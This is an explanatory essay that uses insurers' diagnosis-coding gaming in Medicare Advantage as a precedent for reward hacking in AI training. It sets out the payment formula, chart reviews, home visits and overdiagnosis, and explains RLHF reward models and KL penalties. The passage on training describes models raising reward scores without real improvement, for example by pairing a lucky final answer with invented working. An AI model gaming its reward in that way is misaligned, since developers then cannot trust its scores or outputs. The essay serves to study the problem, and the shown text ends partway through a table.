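# Risk-adjustment gaming in Medicare Advantage as a precedent for AI systems that game their training metrics

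## How Medicare pays insurers by predicted cost, and how AI models are trained on scores

Medicare is the United States' public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members choose between traditional (fee-for-service) Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, and Medicare Advantage (MA), in which it pays a private insurer a fixed sum per enrollee to cover their care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on Medicare payment. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) reports that 34.9 million people, 55 percent of those eligible, had enrolled in MA by 2025. The government paid MA insurers $494 billion in 2024, according to MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024), and the commission projects $615 billion for 2026.

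The fixed sum depends on each enrollee's risk score, which is their predicted cost relative to the average. The score depends on the diagnoses the insurer reports, so insurers can raise the payments they receive by recording more diagnoses. They have done this without a matching rise in illness, though the extent is disputed. MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on MA enrollees in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare, partly because of these extra diagnoses.

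Once a language model can produce fluent text, its developer usually trains it further to raise a score that stands in for what the developer wants, such as a prediction of which answer a human judge would prefer or the result of an automatic test. Models trained this way sometimes raise the score without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The Medicare record's usefulness as a precedent for reward hacking depends on how the two mechanisms work.

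### Why the fixed sum has to vary with health

MedPAC (2026) observes in its June report to Congress that paying for each service gives doctors and hospitals a reason to provide more services, and more intensive ones. A fixed payment removes that reason because the insurer receives the same monthly amount however much care the enrollee uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Advantage (MA)* (2026), the insurer can generally keep what it saves and must bear the loss if costs exceed the payment, though it has to spend at least 85 percent of its revenue on enrollees' care.

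People differ enormously in how much their care costs, and insurers can partly predict who will cost more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten people will cost $5,000 each next year and the tenth will cost $95,000, for an average of $14,000. If Medicare pays a flat $14,000 for each person, an insurer that signs up only the nine healthy people makes $81,000, and whoever covers the tenth loses $81,000, regardless of how good their health plans are. The easiest way to make money under a flat payment is therefore to avoid sick people. An insurer known for looking after them well will attract more of them and lose money.

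The standard remedy is risk adjustment, which pays insurers more for people who will probably cost more. If Medicare could predict the $5,000 and the $95,000 exactly and paid accordingly, the insurer would have no financial reason to prefer one person to another. No one can predict that well, and MedPAC describes a more modest aim, which is to predict costs accurately on average for large groups and so weaken the incentive to seek out profitable enrollees and avoid unprofitable ones.

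Medicare's first payment formula used hardly any information about health. From 1985, Medicare paid private plans 95 percent of what the traditional programme spent on similar people in the same county, on the theory that the plans would be more efficient and could share the savings with taxpayers. *A Review on Methods of Risk Adjustment* describes a grid that grouped people into 122 rate cells, nearly all defined by age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes), residence in an institution, and the parts of Medicare a person had. A 72-year-old man with heart failure could fall into the same cell as a 72-year-old marathon runner.

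*Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice* describes early evidence that plans attracted healthier people than average, even within each cell. It highlights a study by Brown and colleagues, who found that the private plans cost Medicare 5.7 percent more than traditional Medicare would have cost for the same people. Under the 95 percent rule, this implies that the people who joined were roughly 10 percent cheaper to cover than others of their age, sex and county.

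The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, responded by adopting a formula based on groups of related diagnosis codes. In a 2004 paper that MedPAC quotes, Pope and colleagues, who designed the formula, wanted the groups to be specific enough to "minimize opportunities for gaming or discretionary coding". Congress shared their concern, and a 2005 law required CMS to correct payments in 2008, 2009 and 2010 for differences between the diagnoses that MA insurers recorded and those that doctors recorded in traditional Medicare. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended the correction and set minimum sizes for it from 2014. CMS has revised the formula several times. It phased in the latest version between 2024 and 2026 and is keeping it for 2027.

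### From diagnoses to a payment

CMS works out the payment for each enrollee in four operations:

1. Add up the weights for the person's age, sex and recorded conditions. The total is the raw risk score.
2. Divide by the normalisation factor, which is 1.079 for 2027.
3. Cut the result by the coding adjustment, which is 5.9 percent.
4. Multiply by the insurer's base rate.

In one line: payment = base rate × (raw score ÷ 1.079) × 0.941.

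CMS estimates the weights from the diagnoses that doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare recorded in 2018 and the amounts that Medicare spent on the same patients in 2019. It uses regression to find a dollar amount for each characteristic, so that the amounts for each patient add up as closely as possible to what that patient cost in 2019. CMS then divides each dollar amount by an average, $10,402.34, to get a weight. Diabetes has a weight of 0.166 (CMS, 2023), so a record of diabetes was associated with about $1,727 of extra spending in the following year, other recorded characteristics being equal. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* (Carlin, Feldman and Jung, 2026) replicated the current model with ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

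That figure is an average over everyone in traditional Medicare who had the diabetes code, not the price of treating diabetes. It reflects the coding habits of doctors whom traditional Medicare mostly doesn't pay by diagnosis. Their patients had the code because someone needed it to support a claim for a service.

*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* counts 115 condition categories in the model. They are officially called hierarchical condition categories, and under the hierarchy, only the most severe counts when a patient has several grades of one disease on record. For example, stage 5 chronic kidney disease has a weight of 0.815, stage 4 has 0.514 and stage 3 has 0.127, so a patient with all three on record gets 0.815. The weights for unrelated conditions are added together. Some pairs of conditions add a further weight because patients with both cost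 more than the sum of the two. A patient with five or more categories also gets an extra amount, rising from 0.050 for five to 0.728 for ten or more. The model has separate sets of weights for people under 65 with disabilities, people who also have Medicaid, and people in institutions. New Medicare members don't have a prior year of diagnoses, so CMS scores them without any.

Medicare uses diagnoses from one year to set patients' risk scores, and so insurers' payments, for the next. A condition that no one recorded in 2025 added nothing to a patient's 2026 score, even if it was lifelong. A diagnosis counts only if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient hospital visit or a face-to-face visit with a clinician, either in person or by video, and the patient's medical record has to support it. The insurer that receives the payment also submits the diagnoses.

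CMS divides risk scores by 1.079 to keep the average in traditional Medicare at about 1.0. The average drifts upwards as the population changes and doctors record more diagnoses. Under the current model, it rose from 0.992 in 2022 to 1.045 in 2025. Without the division, this drift would raise every payment even though no one had become more expensive relative to anyone else. In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), CMS fitted a straight line to the four yearly averages, which rises by 0.0175 a year, and extended it to 2027 to get 1.079. CMS had first proposed using five years, which gives 1.083, but some commenters thought that was too high. Using four years instead raised every payment by about 0.4 percent.

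Normalisation corrects only for drift in traditional Medicare. If MA insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would have for the same patients, neither the traditional Medicare average nor the normalisation factor changes. Coding intensity is how much higher risk scores are in MA than they would be for the same people in traditional Medicare, whatever the cause. The coding adjustment is meant to offset it. CMS cuts every MA insurer's risk scores by 5.9 percent, the minimum the law allows, and applies the cut to the whole score, including the part based on age and sex. Several commenters on the 2027 rates asked for a larger cut for the insurers that code most heavily. CMS replied that the minimum, applied uniformly, was sufficient.

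The base rate is the only part of the payment formula that differs between insurers. Each year an insurer submits a bid, its estimate of the cost of covering a person with average spending. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark, the most Medicare will pay in a county. Before any quality bonus, the benchmark is between 95 and 115 percent of local spending in traditional Medicare. Nearly all insurers bid below the benchmark and receive their bid plus a share of the difference, usually 65 or 70 percent. They use that share mainly to give enrollees extras such as dental cover or lower premiums.

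### One enrollee, with and without an extra diagnosis

KFF, a health-policy research organisation, applied the formula to an imaginary Mr Smith in *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026). He is 73, lives at home, has no Medicaid, and has type 2 diabetes and heart failure. His insurer then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity. The table below applies the official 2027 weights to the same man, with a base rate of $1,297.74 a month, CMS's projection of average spending per person in traditional Medicare that year. A real insurer's rate would depend on its bid and its county.

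| | Without the extra diagnosis | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | none | 0.186 |
| Raw risk score | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| After dividing by 1.079 | 0.958 | 1.131 |
| After the 5.9 percent cut | 0.902 | 1.064 |
| Payment per month | $1,170 | $1,381 |
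| Payment per year | $14,043 | $16,569 |

One more diagnosis adds about $2,526 to the year's payment, a rise of 18 percent. Using the 2026 factors and an illustrative base rate of $12,000 a year, KFF calculated that payment would rise from $10,943 to $12,911, also 18 percent. The percentages match because normalisation and the coding adjustment shrink the scores with and without the diagnosis in the same proportion, which reduces the dollars a diagnosis adds but not the percentage.

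Mr Smith does meet the definition of morbid obesity, and people with that diagnosis on record in traditional Medicare did cost more than otherwise similar people without it. But his health and what he will cost the insurer are the same in both columns. If his doctor in traditional Medicare would never have recorded the code, the weights for his other conditions already include the average cost of patients like him, whose obesity is not recorded. In the second column, Medicare therefore pays for his obesity twice.

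The 5.9 percent coding adjustment also cuts payments to insurers that code exactly as traditional Medicare does. Without it, the first column would come to about $1,244 a month, so such an insurer loses about $73 a month on Mr Smith to offset its competitors' extra diagnoses. An insurer needs a raw score of about 1.147 to earn the full base rate.

### What the formula measures in place of what Medicare wants

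Medicare wants its members to get the care their health calls for. Its payment formula uses a chain of proxies instead of measuring this directly, and each proxy can separately stop tracking what it stands for.

CMS uses recorded diagnosis codes as a proxy for illness. It doesn't examine patients, so it can miss an illness that was never coded or count one that the patient doesn't have.

Medicare uses predicted cost as a proxy for need. The regression estimates what Medicare spent on people with certain diagnosis codes, and someone who can't get to a doctor costs little, however ill they are. *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score* (2025) describes how some groups spend less than others at the same level of clinical risk because they face obstacles to care, and how a score built on diagnosis codes and spending carries the problems in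 both into the payment.

Finally, the payment is a proxy for care delivered. Medicare bases it on last year's diagnosis codes, and the insurer receives the same amount whether or not anyone treats the condition this year.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that is rewarded in place of the purpose behind it. Gaming means raising the proxy without serving that purpose, and the word as used here implies neither bad intent nor a broken law. A proxy can also work well. CMS took the largest group of patients, those aged 65 and over who live at home and have no Medicaid, sorted them into tenths by predicted cost, and compared predicted with actual spending. In every tenth, predicted cost was between 97.7 and 102.6 percent of actual cost. The test favors the model because CMS had fitted it to the same patients' records, and accurate averages for these tenths leave room for large errors in groups sorted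 some other way. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* rates the adjusted payments as poor predictors of what plans later spend.

### How developers train a model on a score

A language model writes an answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece and draws one, so every complete answer to a prompt also has a probability. Training shifts those probabilities. Deciding which answers to make more likely is hard because no one can write down a formula for a helpful, truthful answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways around this problem, the best known of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

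It begins with comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model to these judgements. A reward model is a second model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The developer assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, by a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model:

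probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that judges will prefer each half the time. If A leads by one point, it predicts that they will prefer A about 73 percent of the time, rising to 88 percent for two points and 95 percent for three. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. When the judges preferred A but the reward model scored B higher, the adjustment raises A's score and lowers B's. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a cost of $4,000.

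Once fitted, the reward model can score millions of answers at little cost, including answers no person has read. The developer then uses it to train the model they want to improve, called the policy. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy.

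Developers don't let the policy chase the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was at the start:

quantity to maximise = average score − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the policy's answers. Drift is zero if the policy has not changed. The developer sets β (beta), which determines how much the score must rise to offset a given amount of drift.

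This trade-off has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(score ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that two answers start out equally likely and one scores a single point higher. With β at 10, the higher-scoring answer ends up with 52 percent of the probability, with β at 1 it gets 73 percent, and with β at 0.25 it gets 98 percent. Now suppose that an answer the starting model would give once in a million times scores three points above all the others. With β at 0.2, the best policy gives that answer about 77 percent of the time. Real training often stops well short of the best policy, partly because the model has to produce a one-in-a-million answer before the algorithm can reinforce it. Still, the arithmetic shows that the penalty only discourages drift from the starting model, and a high enough score can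 outweigh it.

A safeguard is needed because when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to Wang and colleagues, high scores go with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the comparisons used to train the reward model, so the reward model has little data to base their scores on.

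Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model, which is cheaper but brings that model's biases into the scores. Others skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

The other common approach doesn't use preferences. For a programming task, the developer can run the policy's code against a set of automatic tests, and for a mathematics problem, a checker can compare the final answer with the known one. The policy earns the reward only if it passes. This signal is more objective than a judge's taste, and Wang and colleagues note that people often assume it is safe from reward hacking. But the mathematics checker looks only at the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented working earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

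## How insurers recorded more diagnoses

Most diagnoses reach CMS because a doctor treated the condition and recorded it on a claim. CMS also lets insurers add diagnoses themselves, to catch conditions that doctors neglected to record. Weaver, McGinty and colleagues (2024) analysed billions of Medicare records for The Wall Street Journal and estimate that insurers earned about $50 billion in the three years to 2021 from diagnoses that only the insurers had added, for conditions that no doctor or hospital treated.

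### Searching medical records

Chart reviews add more to payments than any other method. Suppose a patient sees a doctor about a sore knee. The doctor writes in the notes that the patient's chronic lung disease is stable, but puts only the knee on the claim. Months later the insurer obtains the notes, sometimes by paying the practice. A coder or software finds the lung disease in them, and the insurer sends CMS a chart review record with the extra code. CMS adds the weight for lung disease to the patient's risk score for the next year, as if the doctor had reported it.

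In 2022, insurers used chart reviews to add diagnoses that raised their payments for 1 in 6 Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers for 1 in 6* (2025). This figure counts only conditions that no doctor or hospital had reported.

| Insurer | Enrollees with a chart review record | With a condition added | With a condition removed |
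|---|---|---|---|
| Centene | 73% | 26% | under 1% |
| UnitedHealth | 77% | 23% | under 1% |
| CVS Health | 86% | 19% | under 1% |
| Elevance Health | 82% | 19% | under 1% |
| Humana | 34% | 9% | under 1% |
| Kaiser Permanente | 27% | 4% | just under 4% |
| All MA insurers | 62% | 17% | just over 1% |

The gap between the last two columns matters because an insurer comparing charts with claims can find two kinds of error. Adding a condition that the patient has but the doctor didn't report raises the payment to the insurer, and removing a reported condition that the chart doesn't support lowers it.

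In an invented example, 200 of an insurer's 1,000 enrollees have diabetes. Doctors leave the code off for 20 of the 200 and wrongly add it for 20 people without diabetes, so the claims show the correct total of 200 cases. An insurer that corrects both kinds of error still reports 200, while one that looks only for missing codes reports 220. With the 2027 factors and the base rate of $1,297.74 a month from Mr Smith's table, each extra case adds about $2,250 a year, so the 20 bring in about $45,000. The 20 added codes are all correct, but Medicare overpays because the insurer left the 20 wrong codes in place.

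An honest review would produce some imbalance, because doctors need only enough codes to support the service and so probably omit more conditions than they invent. KFF also left out cases in which an insurer replaced a whole record, which may hide some removals. But these factors can't easily explain 17 additions for every removal, and Kaiser's additions and removals are nearly even. *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth's Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, describes a lawsuit in which Benjamin Poehling, a former finance director at UnitedHealth, alleges that the company searched for codes to add while ignoring inaccurate ones.

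The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had found the same pattern in records from 2016. Its report *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns* found that over 99 percent of chart reviews added diagnoses. Diagnoses that appeared only on chart reviews brought insurers an estimated $6.7 billion for 2017. For $2.7 billion of that, insurers had not linked the diagnoses to a particular service, so CMS couldn't tell whether they came from face-to-face visits. Almost half of the insurers received such payments for people with no recorded service of any kind in 2016, though these people were few. KFF calculates that unlinked records supplied about a third of the diagnoses insurers added through chart reviews in 2022. CMS will stop counting these records in 2027.

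### Visiting people at home

Insurers also send nurse practitioners to people's homes for health risk assessments, which combine a structured interview with a physical examination and some simple tests. UnitedHealth's HouseCalls unit visited more than 2.7 million people in 2023, and Signify, owned by CVS, made about 2.6 million visits.

Former managers told Weaver and colleagues that insurers scored their enrollees to decide whom to visit. Insurers especially valued people whose earlier visits had produced extra payments, because a diagnosis expires each year unless someone records it again. Call centres then rang the chosen people, up to ten times in Humana's case, and sometimes offered gift cards. During a HouseCalls visit, the nurse enters the patient's answers and test results into a laptop, and the software suggests diagnoses in a "diagnosis cart". The diagnoses count towards the risk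 score because the nurse has seen the patient face to face. The insurer can review the nurse's notes afterwards and add more diagnoses.

One of the suggestions was secondary hyperaldosteronism, a raised level of a hormone linked to high blood pressure. The software proposed it for patients with a history of heart failure or cirrhosis who took certain drugs or had swelling, and nurses didn't have to confirm it with a laboratory test. UnitedHealth diagnosed it 246,000 times after home visits between 2019 and 2021 and received $450 million for it. All other insurers together received $42 million. UnitedHealth's chief physician, Wyatt Decker, called the condition "vastly underdiagnosed". A kidney specialist who studies it said that doctors treat heart failure the same way whether or not they also diagnose secondary hyperaldosteronism.

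A home visit brought in an average of $1,818 in extra payments over those three years, and $2,735 at UnitedHealth. Decker attributed the difference to sicker patients and effective nurses. Sixty percent of UnitedHealth's visits produced at least one new diagnosis that raised payments for a condition no doctor was treating, compared with 39 percent of Humana's.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* (2024) estimates that insurers received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only on health risk assessments or on chart reviews of those assessments. The diagnoses belonged to 1.7 million people. Insurers received $1,869 for each assessment done at home and $365 for each one done in a clinic. UnitedHealth, with 28 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees, received about two-thirds of the money from home assessments and the related chart reviews.

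Of the $7.5 billion, $4.2 billion came from home assessments and chart reviews of those assessments. Weaver and colleagues attribute $15 billion over three years to home visits, or about $5 billion a year. The two estimates are close, but they aren't fully independent because the reporters adapted HHS OIG's method of identifying the visits. Most of the other $35 billion or so in the reporters' total came from ordinary chart reviews, which the $7.5 billion excludes.

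Both estimates assume that a patient received no care for a diagnosis if no service record mentions it, but insurers don't report every service. MedPAC's *Assessing data sources for measuring health care utilization by Medicare Advantage enrollees* (2024) compared the service records with the usage that insurers stated in their bids. For roughly a third of the bids, the records showed over 5 percent less hospital and nursing-facility use than the bids did. Some of the 1.7 million people may therefore have received care that insurers didn't report.

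That explanation works less well for HIV, where the reporters could check prescriptions. Fewer than 17 percent of people whose HIV diagnosis came from an insurer were taking antiretroviral drugs, compared with nearly everyone diagnosed by their own doctor. UnitedHealth objected that its internal data for 2022 showed a treatment rate more than three times what the reporters had found for its patients, and that the pandemic had disrupted care. But the rate in the Medicare data was already low before the pandemic.

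### Prompting, paying and employing doctors

Insurers can also get the patient's own doctor to record more diagnoses. Nicholas Jones, a family doctor who worked for UnitedHealth in Oregon until 2023, told Weaver and colleagues that the company gave him a checklist of possible diagnoses before he saw each MA patient. He had to confirm, reject or defer every item before the software let him finish the visit. Another doctor's list included a lower-leg amputation for a patient who had both legs.

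A UnitedHealth-owned practice offered doctors up to $37.50 a year for each MA patient if they confirmed or ruled out more than 90 percent of the suggested diagnoses, or up to $30,000 for a doctor with 800 such patients. The bonus was the same whether doctors confirmed a diagnosis or ruled it out, but Tom Lin, another former UnitedHealth doctor, said confirming was easier, especially when a colleague had already confirmed the diagnosis and there was no time to rule it out. Some of UnitedHealth's contracts with independent doctors rewarded high risk scores directly. One paid $65 a month per patient to doctors with risk scores 50 percent above average and top quality ratings.

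UnitedHealth's Optum unit employs about 10,000 doctors. Risk scores rose an average of 55 percent in the first year among patients who moved from traditional Medicare into a UnitedHealth plan and saw these doctors. The rise was 30 percent for new enrollees across all MA insurers and 7 percent for people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

UnitedHealth says that its enrollees are sicker and that doctors in traditional Medicare record too few diagnoses. Both could be true, but the company's doctors also treat people in traditional Medicare, and those patients had much lower scores. The doctors diagnosed senile purpura 28 times more often in the company's MA patients. The condition is a harmless bruising of ageing skin, and a diagnosis then brought the insurer about $1,900 a year. If the doctors were only being more thorough, they would presumably have recorded more diagnoses in both groups.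 Jones said that he got no suggested diagnoses for patients outside MA.

These diagnoses reach CMS on ordinary claims for office visits, so estimates that count only chart reviews and home visits, including the $50 billion figure, leave them out.

### Peripheral artery disease, from the test to the payment

Peripheral artery disease is a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, usually the legs. Shelley Manke, a former HouseCalls nurse, said she checked for it by warming the patient's big toes and attaching a portable device called QuantaFlo, which measures blood flow. She had tried it on herself and got varying results. When she and other nurses complained, managers told them to keep using it.

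The Food and Drug Administration described the device as an aid to diagnosis that doctors shouldn't rely on alone. UnitedHealth nevertheless advised nurses in a training manual to diagnose the disease from the device's results. In a 2020 email, a Signify manager told nurses that most insurers' patients had to have the test. CVS later said that the email was badly worded and didn't reflect company policy. Decker said that UnitedHealth expected its clinicians to use their judgement.

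Testing people without symptoms produces many false alarms even when the test is fairly good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, and the test flags 80 of those 100 along with 90 of the 900 healthy people. More than half of the 170 positive results are wrong. These figures are invented and are not QuantaFlo's error rates. Amy Chappell, a 73-year-old neurologist who runs and plays tennis, tested positive during a home visit. Her own doctor said the diagnosis was inaccurate, and UnitedHealth later agreed.

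Each new case of artery disease was worth roughly $2,500 a year to the insurer. Nurses recorded the disease after 568,000 home visits to UnitedHealth enrollees between 2019 and 2021, and those diagnoses added nearly $1.4 billion to Medicare's payments to the company. Diagnoses also came from outside home visits. Naysha Isom, who worked for a UnitedHealth medical group in Las Vegas, said a supervisor pressed her to reconsider after she declined to diagnose the disease from a screening test she distrusted. The Lown Institute's *How one Medicare Advantage insurer made billions from overdiagnosis* counts UnitedHealth's diagnoses of unspecified artery disease from all sources between 2018 and 2021, and finds more than 1.3 million, worth about $4 billion. Over the same years, screening rose sharply in Medicare Advantage while the rate of diagnosis fell in traditional Medicare.

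Insurers were probably overpaid even for correct diagnoses. The payment weight for a disease is based on the costs of traditional Medicare patients who have it, and many of their doctors would have had some reason to look for it. A patient with no symptoms whose disease is found by a toe test is likely to cost less than those patients.

CMS has since narrowed the category that includes the disease, so many of these diagnoses no longer increase payments to insurers. A UnitedHealth lawyer told Senate staff that the company had stopped using QuantaFlo after Medicare's rules changed, according to Becker's *Senate finds UnitedHealth used ‘aggressive strategies’ in Medicare Advantage*. The test's value to patients hadn't changed, which suggests that the payments had made it worthwhile for the company.

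### From true diagnoses to false ones

At best, the toe test finds a real blockage and the patient's doctor treats it. The patient may instead have a mild case that doesn't change their care. A nurse may also exaggerate a doubtful reading into an established disease, or a patient with healthy arteries may be diagnosed by mistake. The insurer received about $2,500 in every case, because the payment formula uses only the diagnosis code.

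Insurers can point to home visits that helped patients. UnitedHealth reported that HouseCalls workers called ambulances 624 times in 2023 after identifying emergencies, and nurses who criticised the coding still said that they had helped some patients with their medicines. But some accurate diagnoses don't change a patient's care, such as senile purpura, which needs no treatment.

Exaggeration often depends on how loosely an insurer reads the coding rules. Nearly everyone gets cataracts in old age, and Medicare pays insurers nothing extra for them, but it paid about $2,700 a year for cataracts caused by diabetes. Some insurers gave the diabetic code to anyone who had both diabetes and a cataract, even when the patient's doctor had recorded the ordinary kind. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office describes similar guidance at UnitedHealth, which let providers diagnose opioid dependence in patients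 who took prescribed painkillers exactly as directed, because they would have withdrawal symptoms if they stopped suddenly.

Some of the diagnoses insurers reported were false. They reported diabetic cataracts in more than 66,000 people who had already had the affected lens replaced with a plastic one. Among nearly 50,000 people who had completed a drug course that almost always cures hepatitis C, insurers told Medicare that more than half still had the disease in a later year.

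Nobody has measured how many diagnoses fall at each point on this scale. Weaver told the Association of Health Care Journalists that many of the questionable diagnoses were plausible and some were certainly accurate, but often nobody intended to treat the conditions. If so, checking codes against medical records will miss much of the problem.

UnitedHealth commissioned FTI Consulting to audit 200 HouseCalls visits from 2025. FTI found support in the record for 96.6 percent of the 494 conditions that raise payment. Healthcare Dive reports that FTI later accepted 12 of the 17 failures based on other data, which raises the figure to 99 percent. But FTI compared the codes with the notes from the same home visit and did no clinical review, as Kelly explains in *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*. A diagnosis of artery disease could therefore pass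 even if the nurse recorded it after a false positive on the toe test. The audit is decent evidence that HouseCalls wasn't submitting codes its nurses had never recorded, but it can't show whether the patients had the conditions or whether anyone went on to treat them.

### AI tools that write notes and suggest codes

Some insurers and their contractors already use AI to search charts. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used ‘Aggressive’ Medicare Strategy* (2026) reports that Senate staff found UnitedHealth had a large workforce for capturing diagnoses and supplemented it with AI. However, most of the evidence on how AI affects coding comes from hospital billing, where a more complex case or visit earns a higher fee, and has little to do with MA risk scores. These uses of AI also differ from reward hacking, because a firm is using AI to raise the firm's own metric.

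Blue Health Intelligence, a data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, attributes $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to hospitals' use of AI for medical coding. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) describes the research, which used commercial insurance claims from 2022 to 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13.1 percentage points, to 59.8 percent, in a tenth of the hospitals, and by 4.2 points in the rest. At the hospitals with the larger rise, the share of maternity admissions coded for anaemia after blood loss rose from 4 to 12.3 percent, while the rate of blood transfusions stayed roughly flat.

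Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, replied that doctors treat many such cases with iron or observation, so the lack of transfusions doesn't mean the diagnosis was wrong. The fast-rising hospitals had also started well below the others, at 4 percent compared with 7.9 percent, which fits his view that they had been recording too few diagnoses. But they ended well above the others, which had reached only 8.2 percent. A bigger weakness is that the comparison sorts hospitals by how fast their coding rose, not by whether they used AI, so it can't establish that AI caused the rise.

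Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looks at six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. These tools listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, and some also suggest billing codes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. The study had no comparison group of systems without scribes, and the rules for choosing these codes changed in 2021. Adoption only accelerated in the early 2020s, so scribes can't account for the whole rise since 2018. Trilliant Health thinks better documentation of work that doctors had previously under-billed is a more likely explanation than fraud.

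Hospitals say their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital wards. It also reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But the index is based partly on the diagnoses hospitals code, so more intensive coding would raise it too. Sicker patients could explain a gradual rise everywhere, but they don't readily explain why the rise was three times as large in a tenth of the hospitals.

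Better evidence may already exist, because AI scribes create a time-stamped digital record of each consultation, which auditors could compare with the codes the hospital billed. Trilliant Health asks why the causes of the increase remain unclear when there is a way to find out.

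## How insurers gain from errors in the cost prediction

Medicare can overpay an insurer even when all the diagnoses are correct and a doctor in traditional Medicare would have recorded the same ones. People with the same risk score go on to cost very different amounts, and the insurer gains if the cheaper ones join it.

Suppose the formula predicts that two women with the same risk score will each cost $12,000 next year, but one will actually cost $8,000 and the other $16,000. An insurer that enrols both receives $24,000 and spends $24,000. If only the first woman joins, the insurer receives $12,000, spends $8,000 and keeps $4,000. The second woman stays in traditional Medicare, which pays her $16,000 in bills, so Medicare spends $28,000 on the pair instead of $24,000. The prediction is correct on average for the two women but $4,000 too high for the one the insurer enrols.

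Favourable selection means that people who cost less than their scores predict join MA more often than people who cost more. It can be large because costs vary widely even among people with the same score. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Medicare Advantage Enrolls Lower-Spending People, Leading to Large Overpayments* adjusted everyone's 2019 spending in traditional Medicare for their risk scores. The average was $11,439, but the median was only $3,742. The cheapest fifth averaged $533 and the most expensive fifth $40,180. A few very costly patients pull the average up, so most people cost less than predicted, and an insurer can gain just by not enrolling the few who cost far more. The 1.7 million people who switched to MA at the end of that year had cost an average of $9,094 after the same adjustment, compared with $11,589 for those who stayed.

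### What happened when diagnoses began to count

CMS brought in the diagnosis-based formula in 2004 to reduce favourable selection. It explained 11 percent of the variation in people's costs, compared with about 1 percent for the old formula. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, tested whether the change worked. (They are not the Brown and colleagues who studied the earlier 95 percent rule.)

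Insurers didn't report their enrollees' costs to CMS at the time, so the economists studied people who switched from traditional Medicare to MA. They used a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to Medicare's own claims. For each of roughly 1,500 switches, they compared the person's spending and diagnoses in the last year before the move with those of people who stayed. Because all the diagnoses came from traditional Medicare, insurers' coding couldn't affect the comparison. For the years before 2004, the economists used the new formula and the old claims to calculate what each person's score would have been.

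| Switchers compared with stayers | Before 2004 | 2004 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the year before the switch | $2,847 lower | $3,020 lower |
| Risk score under the new formula | 0.305 lower | 0.199 lower |
| Spending compared with stayers who had the same score | $172 higher | $1,046 lower |

After 2004, people joining MA had higher risk scores but were no more expensive relative to those who stayed in traditional Medicare, so they now cost less than their scores predicted. The $172 in the first column is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the new formula would have priced the earlier switchers about right. Different people switched once Medicare started paying by that formula, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes.

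The size of the shift is uncertain because there were so few switchers. The fall of about $1,218 in the last row has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $30 to $2,400. When the economists used CMS's official scores for 2004 to 2006 instead of their own reconstructions, switchers in those years cost $1,657 less than their scores predicted.

### Why a better prediction can leave the overpayment in place

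Brown and colleagues explain the result by noting that medical costs vary more among sick people than among healthy ones. Their example has three equally common types of people, with costs given in thousands of dollars.

| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
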